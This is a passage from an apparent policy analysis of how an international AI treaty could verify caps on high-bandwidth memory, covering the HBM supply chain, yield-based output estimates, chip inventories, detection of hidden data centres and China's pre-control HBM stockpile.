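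|---|---|---|---|
| Making the DRAM wafer | Wafers started | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Partly |
| Etching TSVs | Wafers etched | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools only |
| Filling TSVs | Wafers filled | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Attaching carriers | Wafers attached | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Thinning | Wafers ground | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Lightly |
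| Dicing | Good and rejected dies | DISCO, Panasonic, KLA | No |
| Hybrid bonding | Base dies in, stacks out | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | Rejects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

### The makers of the memory and the tools

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97 percent of HBM wafers, according to AI Frontiers, but their ranking is changing quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15 percent. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the investment bank Bernstein estimates Samsung took the lead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion in HBM revenue to SK Hynix's $7.6 billion.

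More companies make the tools for producing HBM than make HBM itself. The South Korean company Hanmi is the main supplier of bonding machines for today's stacks, which use solder bumps, and Hanwha, ASMPT and Besi are trying to catch up. Hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly without solder, would allow taller stacks, but HBM makers have repeatedly postponed it.

A dispute in 2025 showed how much HBM makers depend on their toolmakers. Hanmi had supplied all of SK Hynix's bonding machines until SK Hynix ordered some from Hanwha. In April, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories. Patel and colleagues thought that without them, SK Hynix would have had to stop shipping its main products within months, if not weeks. SK Hynix soon placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned. Withdrawing service could therefore enforce a production limit quickly, and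 service engineers would also know which machines were running.

The December 2024 US export rules also cover certain tools for etching, deposition, lithography, inspection and other steps, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. As the table shows, they leave out most of the machines that assemble the stack. AI Frontiers recommends that the United States consider adding hybrid bonders, plasma dicing machines and the instruments that measure how well the dies line up. It also notes that the controls exempt companies based in Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar rules.

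One benefit of export controls for a treaty is that a licensed sale leaves a record of who bought which machine. For tools sold without a license, inspectors would need the toolmakers' own books, and some of these companies, such as Austria's EV Group, are private and publish no accounts.

### From wafer starts to gigabytes

An inspector who knows only how many wafers a factory starts can estimate its output as

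gigabytes = W × N × D × S × C

where

- W is the number of wafers started;
- N is the number of dies per wafer;
- D is the die yield, the share of dies that work;
- S is the stacking yield, the share of stacks that work;
- C is the capacity of one die in gigabytes.

Dividing the total gigabytes by the capacity of a stack gives the number of stacks. Stack height affects the total only through the stacking yield, because a given set of dies holds the same amount of data however high the maker stacks them.

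At the HBM3 density above, a 2 GB die covers 100 square millimetres, and about 640 whole dies fit on a wafer. Epoch AI cites a rate of 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the Chinese company CXMT by the end of 2026. A factory starting wafers at that rate would produce 38.4 million GB a month if every die and stack worked.

For die yield, Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, cites Reuters figures of 20 to 30 percent at CXMT and around 70 percent at SK Hynix. The table below uses eight-layer stacks. If each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, 92 percent of these stacks work.

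| Die yield | Working stacks per month | Output per month, million GB | Equivalent in H100s, by capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 660,000 | 10.6 | 133,000 |
| 50% | 1,110,000 | 17.7 | 221,000 |
| 70% | 1,550,000 | 24.8 | 310,000 |

For the same number of wafers, the estimates at the lowest and highest yields differ by the memory of 177,000 H100s a month, or about 2.1 million a year. The Reuters figures may also include stacking losses; if so, each output would be about 8 percent higher. Using twelve layers instead of eight would reduce the gigabytes by only 4 percent, but the number of stacks by more than a third.

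Small false declarations would matter too. If the factory's true yield was 70 percent and it declared 65, it could hide enough memory for about 22,000 H100s a month. An outsider would struggle to detect this, because yields normally rise as a factory gains experience and drop when it introduces a new product.

Timing adds another error. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses its memory. While a factory is expanding, this month's finished stacks come from the smaller number of wafers it started months ago, so dividing them by this month's wafer starts makes the yield look too low. Allowing for this delay, and treating published wafer figures as year-end rates, cut Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM by a factor of four.

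An agreement would also have to define its units carefully. AI Frontiers estimates that China could make 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for about 600,000 AI chips if each chip uses eight stacks and 70 percent of the chips work. The chip figure is correct only if the 7 million are stacks. If they are individual dies, they would be enough for less than an eighth as many chips.

### Ordinary DRAM lines

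HBM is a small part of what its makers produce. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) gives third-quarter DRAM revenues of $72.8 billion for Samsung and $55.3 billion for SK Hynix. By Bernstein's estimates, HBM brought in about an eighth of their combined total. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* reports that HBM sells for close to the price of conventional DRAM, so it probably makes up around an eighth of the gigabytes too. An HBM wafer holds about half as many gigabytes as an ordinary one, so HBM may take up a fifth of the two companies' wafers.

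Inspectors would have to watch the other four fifths as well, since a factory can convert an ordinary DRAM line to HBM mainly by adding TSV tools and more machines for making bumps. Patel and colleagues identify the TSV tools as the main bottleneck, which is why the industry now measures HBM capacity by how many wafers can go through the TSV steps. Inspectors would learn more from counting those tools than from counting DRAM wafers, though some of the tools can also make other products, such as interposers.

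Factories also switch from HBM to ordinary memory. In 2026 SK Hynix had trouble with the data signals in its HBM4 and switched part of its capacity to ordinary server and phone memory, according to the research firm TrendForce, which 권 cites. Inspectors would therefore see HBM output rise and fall for innocent reasons.

A party could stay under its ceiling while keeping idle TSV tools beside a large ordinary DRAM business. If it then left the agreement, tools for 30,000 wafers a month would let it make enough memory for 310,000 H100s a month, at a 70 percent yield. The first of that memory would reach finished chips after about five months, by Epoch AI's estimate of the delay, which gives the other side some warning. Seals on the idle tools would make that warning more reliable.

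Bonding tools are a weaker indicator than TSV tools because other industries buy them. The Chinese company YMTC uses hybrid bonding for flash memory, and Huawei is introducing it in phone chips. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of hybrid bonder, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. We can't infer from that increase how much HBM China plans to make, particularly since current HBM doesn't use hybrid bonding.

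Inspectors would also have to decide which buildings count as part of a factory. The December 2024 export rule (Federal Register, 2024) treats each building as a separate facility. But if a building is connected to one that makes advanced chips, so that production can run across both, toolmakers must assume it makes advanced chips too unless they can show otherwise. A treaty would need a similar provision, because a company could make dies in an inspected building and stack some of them next door.

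### The countries and companies that would have to take part

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could also halt production if necessary, because there are so few sites to watch. They are probably right about the number of sites. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports that Counterpoint expects most major new DRAM factories to open only in 2028, so the list would change little before then. However, few of those sites are in the two countries that matter most to an agreement.

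Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean, so South Korea would have to admit inspectors to its most valuable factories. Japan would have to open the records of DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu and Tokyo Electron. Japan has resisted American measures before. AI Frontiers attributes the decision to keep CXMT off the main US trade blacklist to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which relies on China for 45 percent of its revenue. Japan might accept a treaty more easily if China had signed it, because Japanese companies would be less likely to lose Chinese customers by cooperating.

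Most advanced packaging takes place in Taiwan. China does not recognise Taiwan as a state, so Taiwan could hardly sign the treaty as one. A precedent for working around this is the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection of Taiwan's nuclear sites, although Taiwan is not a member.

The companies would object to revealing their yields, because competitors could use them to work out what a stack costs to make and customers could use them to judge how hard to bargain. CXMT's figures became public only because two unnamed people gave them to Reuters. Inspectors could also see how each maker arranges its TSVs. Patel and colleagues describe this arrangement as proprietary and as one of the main differences between the three companies' products.

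The number of makers is also growing. In China, CXMT and the smaller XMC are increasing their HBM production, and Epoch AI expects JHICC and Swaysure to have meaningful capacity by 2030. Taiwan's Nanya, Winbond and Powerchip make mostly older kinds of DRAM and together earn about 3 percent of the world's DRAM revenue. They don't compete in HBM today, but a cap that made HBM scarcer would give them a reason to buy TSV tools.

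A hidden stacking line, supplied with dies from a declared factory, is a more realistic way to cheat than a completely secret source of HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for frontier AI chips infeasible at present because of their size and complexity, and much the same should apply to modern DRAM factories.

### Counting without knowing the yield

Inspectors who count the stacks that pass the final test don't need to know the yield. A sealed meter on each test machine could report only how many stacks of each type had passed, and cameras could help confirm that no stacks left by another route. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that most of the verification methods they review need years of development. They also argue that physical access can often replace technology, so inspectors could begin by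 watching the test lines in person. They expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective too, including for checking claims about chip production.

Test meters would still not detect a hidden stacking line that used dies the factory had declared defective. To rule this out, inspectors would have to count the rejected dies and see them destroyed. The factory in the example would reject 5.8 million dies a month at a 70 percent yield and 13.4 million at 30 percent. If 1 percent of those 13.4 million dies were usable and went missing, they would hold as much memory as about 3,400 H100s. The uncertainty is therefore greatest in new factories with low yields, including China's, where American negotiators would probably most want an accurate count.

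Serial numbers would help inspectors check stacks that had already left the factory. The industry standard for HBM provides for each stack to carry an electronic identity that includes its maker, production date and serial number. If makers registered these numbers, an inspector could read a stack's identity in a data centre years later and check whether the maker had declared it. A cheating maker could give undeclared stacks the numbers of declared ones, but it would risk exposure if inspectors found the same number twice.

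Inspectors could also check the makers' sales against buyers' records. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, reports that SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, and Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia alone uses 52 percent of the world's HBM. With so few large buyers, inspectors could check most deliveries this way. The method works best when the seller and buyer are in different countries. If CXMT sold stacks to Huawei, the Chinese government could make sure that both companies' records matched.

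Customs data already give outsiders a rough picture of HBM production. Bernstein based its HBM estimates on South Korea's exports by region, using South Chungcheong province for Samsung, which packages its HBM there, and North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi for SK Hynix. In September, Samsung's exports were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK Hynix's, but Kwon cautions that this does not mean Samsung's HBM cost four times as much. Such figures could reveal a large undeclared shipment, but an inspector could not determine from them how many gigabytes it contained.

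American export filings have had a separate licence code since December 2024 for HBM that leaves under the exception for older stacks, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. If all exporting countries used codes for the type and number of stacks, inspectors could add up trade in HBM without relying on prices or weights.

### Counting at the packaging step

Packaging is the last point at which HBM passes through a small number of sites. TSMC dominates this packaging for advanced accelerators, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or yield. Each accelerator model carries a known number of HBM stacks, so an inspector can multiply the number of packages by the stacks in each and compare the total with the memory makers' deliveries. The count would include both imported and domestic stacks, regardless of the yields at the factories that made them.

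Failed packages would leave a much larger gap than the 1 percent that the American rule tolerates. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of Huawei's packages work. If that rate applied to all 1.55 million stacks from the example factory, 310,000 of them would end up in failed packages each month, holding as much memory as 62,000 H100s. Inspectors would have to see those packages destroyed, because some of the stacks might still work and a party could recover them after the count had written them off.

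Smugglers are known to recover HBM stacks from packages. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it, according to AI Frontiers. A count of packages alone would have recorded that memory as part of finished chips. Inspectors therefore need to record which logic die each stack sits beside and where the package goes next. They would also need to count accelerators that use GDDR or LPDDR separately, since those accelerators may never pass through an HBM packaging line.

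Even a count accurate to within 1 percent could miss 248,000 GB of the example factory's monthly output at a 70 percent yield. That error is small compared with a national ceiling of hundreds of millions of gigabytes, but it equals the memory of nearly 200 clusters at the monitoring threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Production counts can therefore support a national ceiling, but inspectors would need other methods to find small hidden clusters.

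## Counting installed memory compared with counting FLOP

Once chips are in data centres, their memory is hardly easier to count than their arithmetic speed, because inspectors would count the chips and look up both figures in the same specifications. Both are much easier to count than total training FLOP, which depend on how the owner uses the chips. Memory is still easier to count than arithmetic speed in a few cases, such as when a chip's speed is disputed or when memory stacks are not yet part of a chip.

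### Four quantities compared

| Question | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Arithmetic speed (FLOP/s) | Total training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it fixed at manufacture? | Yes, for HBM | Only the maximum | Only the maximum | No |
| Does it depend on number format or software? | Hardly | On clock settings | On both | On both |
| Can inspectors check it without seeing the workload? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only an upper limit |
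| Can the owner change it later? | Only by switching parts on or off, for HBM | Within limits | Within limits | It grows with use |

The case for counting memory rests mostly on capacity. A packaging firm sets an accelerator's HBM capacity when it attaches the stacks. *Testing and Training HBM (High Bandwidth Memory) DRAM Using IEEE 1500* (Patel, 2024) explains that owners can't expand or replace HBM afterwards, and that a fault in it can make the whole chip useless. Capacity also stays the same in every number format.

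Arithmetic speed has no such single value. The H100's rating varies fourfold depending on the number format and whether the rating assumes sparsity. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), which proposes a standard unit for computing power, has users halve Nvidia's sparse ratings before comparing chips. This step is easy to forget. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives the version of the H100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot a 16-bit peak of 1,513 TFLOP/s, which is Nvidia's figure with sparsity. That figure puts the chip's balance point at about 757 operations per byte, twice the correct value.

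Total training FLOP are even harder to count. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts the operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If equivalence follows bit length, 10²⁴ operations at 8 bits count as 10²⁴, but the same number at 32 bits counts as 2 × 10²⁴. Inspectors would have to know what ran on the chips and in which format. Otherwise, they could only calculate an upper limit. A thousand H100s running at their 16-bit peak for a year could perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, 31 times what the draft allows for one training run. The owner would then have to account for enough of the chips' time to show that the remaining time was not enough for a forbidden run.

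Capping either installed memory or installed FLOP/s avoids that work. To know how an owner was using the memory, the parties would also need the kind of monitoring that training limits require. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that H100s already have counters for both FLOP and memory accesses, which a monitoring system could adapt. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose combining security features in chips with network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They think the technical methods need substantial development before they could withstand a determined state.

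### One count gives every total

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists memory and operations per second as two ways to measure computing resources. Among the things a verification system could check, it includes the total number of AI chips in use. If every chip model has an agreed specification, that number is enough to calculate any of the installed totals:

total = n₁ × s₁ + n₂ × s₂ + …

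where n is the number of chips of each model and s is that model's rating in gigabytes, terabytes per second or TPP.

Suppose inspectors find 5,000 H100s, 2,000 H20s and 1,000 of Huawei's 910Cs at a site. Together the chips have 720,000 GB of memory, about 28,000 TB/s of bandwidth and a TPP of about 96 million. The site is equivalent to 9,000 H100s by memory capacity, 8,300 by bandwidth and 6,100 by TPP. The inspectors do the same work whichever metric is used, though the choice matters a great deal to the owner. If the owner had hidden another 500 H100s, each total would be 500 H100-equivalents too low.

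Counting could begin without new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stay where they are. Later chips could prove their location remotely by answering signals from servers at known places, since the delay in each answer limits how far away the chip can be. The weakness is that anyone who extracted the secret key inside a chip could fake its answers. These methods apply whether the treaty limits memory or arithmetic.

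### When the model name is not enough

The same model name can cover different amounts of memory. Nvidia sold the A100 with 40 or 80 GB, and the H100 comes with 64, 80 or 94 GB. Even H100s with 80 GB can differ in bandwidth, since the version in *Beyond Accuracy* uses older HBM2E memory and reaches 2.0 TB/s instead of 3.35 TB/s. Inspectors therefore have to record the exact version, which they would also need to know to determine arithmetic speed.

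Inspectors cannot determine the capacity of a high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack just by looking at it. The HBM2 standard from JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body, gives stacks with two, four and eight memory dies the same typical height, 720 micrometres. Micron explains that its four-die HBM2E stack has a thicker top die, which brings it to the same height as the eight-die stack. An X-ray that showed the separate layers would let inspectors count the dies, but they would still need to know how much memory each die holds.

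Some of the memory in a package may be switched off. Nvidia's H200 has six 24 GB stacks, or 144 GB, but users can access only 141 GB. Over a million chips, the difference comes to 3 million GB, as much as 37,500 H100s have. Manufacturers disable memory for ordinary reasons, such as making chips with small defects usable. A party to a treaty might do it to lower its declared total, then switch the memory back on after leaving the agreement. Cadence, which sells software for testing chip designs, lists an instruction for disabling channels among the HBM3 functions it supports. Counting all installed memory, except what the manufacturer has permanently disabled, would remove the incentive to switch memory off to lower the total.

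Bandwidth also depends on how fast the memory runs. The HBM3 standard allows up to 6.4 gigabits per second on each data wire, or 819 GB/s for a whole stack, according to JEDEC. The H100's stacks deliver 670 GB/s each, or about 5.2 gigabits per second per wire. At the standard's maximum, the same five stacks would deliver 4.1 TB/s, 22 percent more than Nvidia's rating. Not every chip could run reliably at that speed, so the parties would have to agree whether to count the maker's setting or the highest speed that works in a test.

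Memory outside the package is easier to change. Workshops in China have rebuilt RTX 4090 gaming cards with 48 GB of GDDR instead of the original 24 GB, and anyone can add memory modules to a server. A cap that covered this memory would lose much of the benefit of counting something fixed at the factory. Inspectors would need seals or repeat visits to detect an upgrade that left the card's arithmetic speed unchanged.

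### Reading a stack's identity

JEDEC's HBM2 standard describes an 82-bit record that a tester can read from each stack. It contains:

- a 34-bit serial number, enough for about 17 billion stacks;
- codes for the maker and the place of manufacture;
- the year and week of production;
- the memory density, and whether the stack has eight memory dies or fewer;
- which of the eight channels are present and working.

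HBM3 has a similar record, and Patel notes that testers can still read a unique identity through the same test port. Inspectors could therefore use the record to answer several of the questions they can't answer by looking at a stack.

Reading a memory stack's identification record is harder inside a data centre. The test port faces the logic die, so inspectors would normally have to use the accelerator's own software, which its designer writes and its owner runs. The HBM2 record has no digital signature, so altered software could report a false serial number. The standard also requires 60 other test connections to reach the outside of the package, but the memory maker decides what they do. Inspectors would therefore need the maker's documentation, and would probably have to take the chip out of its server. The HBM2 version of the standard assigns maker codes only to Samsung, SK Hynix and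 Micron, so an agreement would also need a reliable way to identify Chinese stacks.

Because of these limits, the identifiers suit laboratory spot checks better than a daily inventory. Inspectors would not need to remove many chips. If 1 percent of the chips at a large site had more memory than their owner declared, a random sample of 299 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If 5 percent did, 59 would be enough. The inspectors would have to choose the chips themselves. Sampling would work just as well for finding chips with undeclared arithmetic speed.

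### Where memory is still easier to check

For finished chips, the clearest advantage of counting memory is that it avoids disputes over how to rate arithmetic performance. Nvidia's Rubin is rated at more than twice as many H100s in some number formats as in others. A new format could reopen the dispute for chips already in the inventory, but it wouldn't change how many gigabytes of memory they have. Still, negotiators need to settle the rating only once for each chip model, and the draft treaty already avoids part of the problem by excluding sparsity from TPP.

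The case for counting memory is stronger for unfamiliar chips. Suppose a party declares an accelerator that has never had a public datasheet. To measure its arithmetic speed, inspectors would need programs optimized for that design. The inspected party might have the best programs and could provide slower ones, so the result would be only a lower limit. The size of the logic die is not a reliable guide either. The H20's logic die is as large as the H100's, but the H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed.

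Inspectors can test memory more simply, by writing known data to every address and reading it back. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) used a standard program to measure the sustained bandwidth of an H100 and an H200. Its test filled most of the memory with 80 GB of data, although about 4 GB would have been enough to measure bandwidth. A treaty inspector would want the larger test because it also checks part of the capacity. The party's software could still hide some of the memory, so inspectors would also need to open or X-ray a few chips. But they can learn much more about capacity by counting stacks and layers than they can about speed by looking at a logic die.

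The third case is loose memory stacks, which have capacity but no arithmetic speed. An inventory in FLOP/s would omit them until someone packaged them with a logic die, so it would understate the potential computing power of a party with a large stockpile.

### Finding hardware that nobody declared

All these checks require inspectors to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that undeclared sites are mostly detectable above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW of power, if the owner makes no effort to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes unreliable. A 10 MW site needs a large cooling plant, which looks odd beside a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

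The 10 MW figure comes from one open study of satellite images, whose software missed four data centres in the sample, all below 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may do better, especially if they combine images with other information. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that even 100,000 could operate under the sea, though only if demanding conditions are met. It describes underground sites as much easier to maintain.

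This is why Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret buildings. Existing chips limit how well that works. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest but still leave about a million unaccounted for. If each had 80 GB, the missing memory would total 80 million GB, but measuring the gap in gigabytes wouldn't make the chips easier to find.

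Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites in a country whose grid data the inspectors trust. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that 16 H100s with their servers and cooling draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use much less power at night, while a training site runs around the clock. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a similarly steady load in a typical month, so a training site with its own meter would stand out. British Columbia's electricity company has already used feeder and meter data to find cannabis farms that were stealing power, many of which drew about as much as the 16 H100s, and cut theft by more than 80 percent.

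A site behind the meter of a large factory would not stand out, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that use at least five times as much power as a 16-chip cluster. If k of N possible hosts conceal a cluster, the number of random visits needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one is roughly

N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

For 131 hidden clusters, that is about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year over two years. By comparison, the US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The estimate assumes that every visit to a host finds the hidden chips. It also assumes that the grid data has not been falsified, so it applies better to a government looking for private violators than to one looking for its rival's secret programme. A government hiding a site could falsify the records or generate the power off the grid.

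Counting in gigabytes does not change these detection limits, because heat, electricity use and buildings reveal a site whatever unit the treaty uses. A site with just under 10,000 H100s could hold almost 800,000 GB, about 625 times the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. Newer chips would let a site hide more memory for the same power. By Parshall's method, a server with eight B200s has about 1,536 GB and draws 18 kW, while sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB and draw 26 kW.

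A memory limit can increase the number of small sites a violator needs. In the usual method of training across distant sites, each site holds a full copy of the model and exchanges updates only occasionally. Less memory per site means a smaller model, which has to train on much more text to reach the same quality. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, showed that fifty A100s would stay below a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents of arithmetic speed while holding 4,000 GB. Adding a memory limit of 1,280 GB would force a violator to use about five times as many sites for the same model quality and raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run by roughly half.

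Parshall adapted Rahman's simulator and assumed faster internet links. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-chip sites, the memory limit raised the number of sites from 131 to 298 and cut the necessary inspections from about 2,650 a year to 1,170. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, it raised the number of sites only from 13 to 15, and inspectors would still have to make more than 21,000 visits a year.

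## Declaring memory stockpiled before export controls

Factory counts cover only the memory made after inspectors arrive. By the time the US control on HBM took effect at the end of 2024, Chinese firms had already bought about 13 million stacks, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. At 16 GB each, those stacks hold 208 million GB, the same amount as the memory in 2.6 million H100s. Most of them are probably inside accelerators by now, but outsiders can only estimate how many are left. An agreement would therefore need a baseline declaration, in which each party lists the memory it already has, and terms that give parties more reason to declare their memory honestly than to hide it.

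### One firm's estimate

The earliest published version of the figure seems to be in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article from April. It reports that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C chips, and names Samsung as the main supplier. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published in September, reports that Samsung had supplied 11.4 million of the stacks, 7 million of them in the month between the control's announcement and its enforcement. It says Samsung had memory to spare because it had failed to win orders for Western accelerators.

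Most other accounts repeat these numbers. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* credits them to SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI starts its calculation from the 13 million stacks. AI Frontiers gives the same total but attributes all of it to Samsung, with 6 million stacks before the announcement and 7 million after. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Samsung sold only 4.4 million before the announcement, and the other 1.6 million came from other suppliers or by other routes. The AI Frontiers version looks more like a slightly altered copy of these figures than an independent estimate.

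So the figure comes from one firm, and the public text of its articles gives the totals but not the method. SemiAnalysis also campaigns for strict controls on HBM, which would give Chinese negotiators an easy reason to reject its numbers, even if they are correct.

There is independent evidence that the stockpile existed, but not of its size. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found Samsung or SK Hynix memory in the 910C. ChinaTalk's *Mapping China's HBM Advances* reports that Samsung supplied most of the HBM2E in the 910C and the older 910B, which has half as many stacks, before the export control. Counting finished chips gives a minimum size for the stockpile. Epoch AI thinks Huawei used it to make about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, and those chips contain 6.1 million stacks. The other 6.9 million are much harder for outsiders to confirm.

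Samsung's sales records could answer most of the question. If South Korea joined the agreement, its government could check how many stacks Samsung shipped to China and when. But the records would show only the first buyer, and SemiAnalysis believes other Chinese companies bought much of the memory and passed it on to Huawei.

### What was left for 2026

Epoch AI estimates the remainder in five steps.

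1. The stockpile was 13 million stacks of 16 GB, or 208 million GB.
2. Huawei received 80 percent of it, or 166.4 million GB.
3. The 300,000 910Bs have 64 GB each and the 610,000 910Cs have 128 GB, which makes 97.3 million GB in finished chips.
4. Only 80 percent of packages work, so making those chips used up 97.3 / 0.8 = 121.6 million GB.
5. That leaves 44.8 million GB. Allowing for failures, each working 910C takes 160 GB, so Huawei could make another 280,000.

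Some foreign HBM also reached China unofficially after the control took effect, so Epoch AI raises the estimate to 430,000 chips.

The packaging yield is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table repeats the calculation with a yield of 90 percent.

| Huawei's share of the stockpile at the start of 2026 | 80% yield | 90% yield |
|---|---|---|
| In finished chips, million GB | 97.3 | 97.3 |
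| In failed packages, million GB | 24.3 | 10.8 |
| Loose stacks, million GB | 44.8 | 58.3 |
| 910Cs that Huawei could still make | 280,000 | 410,000 |

Raising the yield by an eighth raises the number of chips by almost half. The effect is this large because the number of leftover stacks is the difference between two large numbers, and because a higher yield also means more working chips from each leftover stack. The difference in loose stacks alone is 13.5 million GB, the memory of 169,000 H100s.

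The number of chips already made is also uncertain. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. If Huawei had made only 300,000 910Cs from the stockpile instead of 610,000, it would have had enough memory for 590,000 more, even at the lower yield, which is very close to the reported plan. The match may be a coincidence, but a remainder twice as large as Epoch AI's estimate would fit the Bloomberg report well.

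An outsider using these methods could catch a false declaration of loose stacks only if it were very inaccurate. If China declared 2.8 million loose stacks but had 3.6 million, Epoch AI's model could not reveal the discrepancy, because it is consistent with the lower figure at an 80 percent yield and the higher one at 90 percent.

In the table, loose stacks and failed packages add up to 69.1 million GB at either yield, which also suggests a better check. Inspectors who knew how much memory Huawei had received and had counted its finished chips could ask to see the rest without knowing the yield. Huawei would have to show them that memory as usable stacks or as scrap.

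### Whether the stock is spent

Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. That date now looks too early. In 2026, Epoch AI assumed that Huawei would use up the last of the stockpile that year.

Market reports are consistent with Huawei running out of stockpiled memory, but they don't prove it. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that buyers had taken all the available chips. The price of a 910C board has risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000, according to TrendForce. A memory shortage could explain both, but so could strong demand for AI chips. Strong demand seems at least as good an explanation, because the price of the 950PR, which probably contains no HBM, also rose by about 30 percent over the same period.

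There are also hints that some stacks remain. In June, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, thought that Chinese chip designers would still prefer foreign HBM if they could get it, including from inventories built up before the control, but gave no figure for those inventories. In November, Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, noted that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer, although no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume. That memory is unlikely to be the old stockpile. According to Epoch AI, even the smaller version of the 950DT needs 24 GB stacks, while the stockpiled ones hold 16 GB and are too slow.

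Huawei has probably used most of the stockpile, with a smaller, unknown amount left at Huawei and other firms. The used stacks still exist inside chip packages. If Huawei packaged its whole share at an 80 percent yield, about 133 million GB would be in 1.19 million working chips, and 33 million GB would be in failed packages. A memory cap would have to count the memory in the working chips, and inspectors would also have to account for the memory in the failed packages.

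### What a baseline declaration would list

A declaration needs a single date and hour for all its entries, because memory stacks keep moving from warehouses to packaging lines to data centres. If the date differed between sites, a party could count the same stack twice or leave it out. The table lists the five places where memory could be at that moment.

| Item | What the party would declare | How inspectors could check it |
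|---|---|---|
| Loose stacks | Maker, type, serial number and location | Count the trays and test a random sample |
| Stacks in unfinished packages | Number and type at each packaging site | Visit on the declaration date and follow each batch to the end |
| Installed chips | Number of each model at each site, including spares and unsold chips | Count chips and compare with sales records |
| Scrap | Failed packages, rejected stacks and past destruction | Examine what remains and watch its destruction |
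| Stock held abroad | Memory its companies own in other countries | Compare with the host country's declaration |

Loose stacks are the easiest to identify, since inspectors can still read each one's electronic identity directly. They are also the easiest to hide, because they use no electricity, give off no heat and take up little space. Without their protective trays, 2.8 million of them would fill about a quarter of a cubic metre. But they are useless until packaged, and inspectors at the packaging lines might notice stacks whose identities were missing from the declaration.

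Installed chips should include both domestically made accelerators and complete ones bought from abroad, such as Nvidia's H20. The declaration also has to cover every company. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of the stockpile, or 41.6 million GB, went to firms other than Huawei. AI Frontiers names Baidu as another buyer.

Scrapped memory would be the hardest for an honest party to account for. Packaging firms had no reason to keep failed chips for a future treaty, and some have probably thrown them away without recording how many memory stacks they contained. China could then fail to account for several million gigabytes without having hidden any. The parties would have to accept factory test records as evidence of past losses, or agree in advance on how much memory could go unaccounted for.

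### Reasons to declare too little or too much

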